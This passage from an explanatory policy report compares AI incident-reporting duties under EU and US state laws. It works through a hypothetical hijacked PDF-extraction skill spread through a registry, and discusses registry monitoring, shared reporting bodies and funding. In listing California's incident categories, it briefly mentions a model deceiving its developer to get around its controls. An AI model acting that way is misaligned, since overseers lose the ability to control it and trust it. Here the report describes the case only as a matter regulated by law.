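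A product builder that suspects the base model's developer of breaking the rules can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. No similar channel exists for complaints about the many small makers the rules exempt.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train frontier models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list four kinds of incident:

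- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model, outside a test, that gets around its developer's controls and clearly raises catastrophic risk

The last kind is unusual because the developer must report it even if nobody has been harmed, whereas under the EU's definition an incident counts only after harm has occurred.

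New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also covers large frontier developers. From 2028 it will require them to pay for annual independent audits.

| Law | Who must monitor or report | Applies from | Does it reach a small skill author, a registry or a redistributor? |
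|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | August 2025 | No, unless one of them also trains or heavily modifies such a model |
| EU Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Only one that becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | No |
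| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No |

A large AI company may also run a registry, as Anthropic does, but these laws regulate the company because of its models, not its registry. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

### One harmful update in three products

Suppose a volunteer in Canada maintains a free skill that extracts text from PDF files. A French company uses it in a product that ranks job applicants, an Irish company in an office assistant, and a Californian company in a customer-service agent. An attacker takes over the volunteer's account and publishes a version that also copies every document to an outside server.

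The volunteer has no legal duty to notice the problem. The registry doesn't either, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload. From December 2027, the French company will have to monitor its product under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act. Even then, it might miss the problem if it only checks the product's performance, because the skill still extracts text correctly and the rankings don't change. It would also have to monitor where the product sends data.

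Several other laws require reports. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the employers who use the French product must normally notify their data authority within 72 hours of learning about the theft. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of commercial software, may require the French and Irish companies to send a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, the French company will probably also have to report a serious incident under the AI Act, because data protection is a fundamental right. The Californian company may have to tell the people whose data it lost, but SB 53 doesn't apply to it, because it trained no frontier model and stolen documents aren't on the law's list of incidents to report.

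Withdrawing the skill depends mostly on the registry. Under the Digital Services Act, a registry that stores the file must give people a way to report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about the attack and doesn't act quickly. Each of the three companies can also disable the skill in its own product. Before doing so, the French company should save a copy of the affected version, because until it has told the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could hide the cause.

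Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn the other two companies, so the Irish company might first hear about the attack from a news story. The French authority must notify the European Commission, but nobody has to tell the registry or ask which other products contain the skill. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that no body has a mandate to combine or publish them.

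### What incident records show about these duties

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched public records for signs that companies had monitored their AI systems. Of the 1,365 entries they started with in the AI Incident Database, they kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search the reports for keywords and other details related to nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

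In 77.1% of the incidents, a keyword search found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among incidents serious enough to require a report under Article 73, 82.9% had no sign of one. These figures don't show how often companies broke the law, because the EU's high-risk rules did not yet apply and the database covers the whole world. Journalists also seldom mention whether a company had a monitoring system, so the search can easily miss one.

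Companies themselves detected only 24 of the 480 incidents in the study. Of those 24, 87.5% at least partly met the Article 72 standard, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because how an incident was detected counted toward its Article 72 score. Companies also fix many problems before the public hears of them, and the database omits those cases. The study is better evidence that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company was monitoring than that monitoring makes companies comply.

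Sidhu and colleagues reviewed definitions, classification systems, monitoring practices and reporting methods from regulators and independent groups, and surveyed companies' monitoring policies. They found that these differ so much that incidents are hard to compare, and they consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a major gap.

The differences would affect how the PDF skill is counted, because its single harmful version damaged three products and there is no agreed rule for whether that makes one incident or three. The review also found no widely used system for reporting near misses, although other high-risk industries have them. The test skill from the security firm AIR might therefore leave no official record, no matter how many agents it reached.

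One company's automatic monitoring cannot replace reports from other people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Their review proposes a common reporting template, which would at least let investigators match reports from different companies.

### Drug companies and volunteer registries

Drug law gives most of these responsibilities to one organisation. In the EU, a company with permission to sell a medicine must run a surveillance system, put a qualified person permanently in charge of it, and forward reports of serious suspected side effects within 15 days. If the company fails to meet these duties, the regulator can fine it or suspend its permission. Revenue from sales helps pay for the surveillance.

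A free skill has no licence that could be suspended, and it often earns no income. A volunteer who had to follow the rules for drug companies would probably stop publishing or publish anonymously. Registries are better placed to monitor skills, but some of the most important ones have very little money for it.

Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, reports that PyPI had one full-time safety employee in May 2026, Mike Fiedler, who worked with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. If Fiedler had spent 1,760 hours in 2025 only looking at new files, he would have had 1.6 seconds for each of the 3.9 million published that year. If he had instead spent those hours on the year's more than 2,000 malware reports, he would have had at most 53 minutes for each, with no time left to build better defences.

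Companies that sell AI products can afford more monitoring, but they don't have to protect every customer equally. Anthropic scans add-ons for malware only on Enterprise plans, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Claude reads each uploaded or edited skill or plugin, then passes it, warns about it or blocks it. The scan doesn't cover MCP servers or skills the organisation had before switching it on. It also doesn't cover skills uploaded through the API, according to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*.

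Smaller customers on the Team plan can use add-ons but don't get the scan. Enterprise plans require at least 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), so a ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. The article contrasts this with Microsoft, which scans every extension in its VS Code editor's marketplace for free and uninstalls those it blocks.

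The accounting firm has forty people and could buy an Enterprise plan, but its two MCP servers would still go unscanned. A small firm is less likely to have a security team, so it probably needs the scan more. Most of the cost of scanning a file comes from the first scan. If Anthropic shared results between customers, it could, at almost no extra cost, warn small firms about files it had already scanned.

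### Whether registries should have a duty to monitor

The main argument for giving registries a duty to monitor is that a registry can check each version once for everybody and stop new installs. At present, a registry may save money by checking less, while its users bear most of the harm.

The cost of a duty would depend on what it required. A registry that had to respond to reports at any hour would need about five full-time people to cover the 168 hours in a week, allowing for holidays and illness. At $150,000 each, that would cost $750,000 a year. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a volunteer registry might have to close or block users in countries with the rule. Skill makers who used it would then move to a commercial registry, or to code-sharing sites where nobody reviews skills.

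Heavy fines could also lead registries to remove anything doubtful. Most scanner warnings about skills are false alarms, so honest makers would suffer most. And a company that runs both an agent and its registry could use a safety duty as an excuse to exclude rivals' components. Letting makers appeal to someone outside the company would make such exclusion harder.

Lawmakers could limit these effects by making the duty depend on how widely a component is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should fit the purpose of a rule, and mentions the number of users as an alternative to computing power. A threshold based on computing power could never cover a skill, even one that a million people install, because writing a skill involves no training.

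Every registry could have a few easy duties, such as publishing a contact address and a machine-readable list of withdrawn versions. Only registries with many installs would have to scan new versions or answer reports within hours. This seems better than giving every registry the full set of duties or, as at present, none, although operators might split a large registry into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

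### A shared reporting body

In the PDF skill case, a shared reporting body could connect complaints from France, Ireland and California and warn every registry that lists the skill. Bommasani and colleagues support a reporting system for harm from widely used AI models. They expect existing regulators could deal with many of the problems it revealed without new powers over AI.

Companies may fear that a report will lead to a lawsuit or a fine. Aviation partly solved this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA get some protection from penalties. An AI reporting body could offer similar protection, but not to a company that knowingly left a harmful component in use.

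Reports may also contain clients' data or instructions for repeating an attack, so the body couldn't publish everything. It might share the content hash of a harmful file with registries within minutes and release the details after users had removed their copies. Governments might not trust a central body based in another country. National bodies using the same reporting form could avoid this problem, but they would be slower to notice patterns across borders.

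### Who should pay

Large AI companies are the obvious source of money, because free skills and servers make their agents more useful. They could pay through donations or a compulsory levy. A levy of 0.01% on $50 billion of revenue would raise $5 million a year, enough for about 33 safety staff at $150,000 each, compared with the one PyPI had.

Donations are quicker to arrange, but a donor can stop paying after a bad quarter or after the registry removes one of the donor's products. Donors may also prefer to fund the registries their own agents use. A levy is steadier and treats competitors alike, but companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, and a government would have to decide which registries deserve the money.

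Public money can come with its own conditions. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant because the terms would have restricted its diversity work. The grant would have paid for tools to check new packages automatically at upload. A registry with several funders could refuse such terms, or a donor's demands, without giving up the work.
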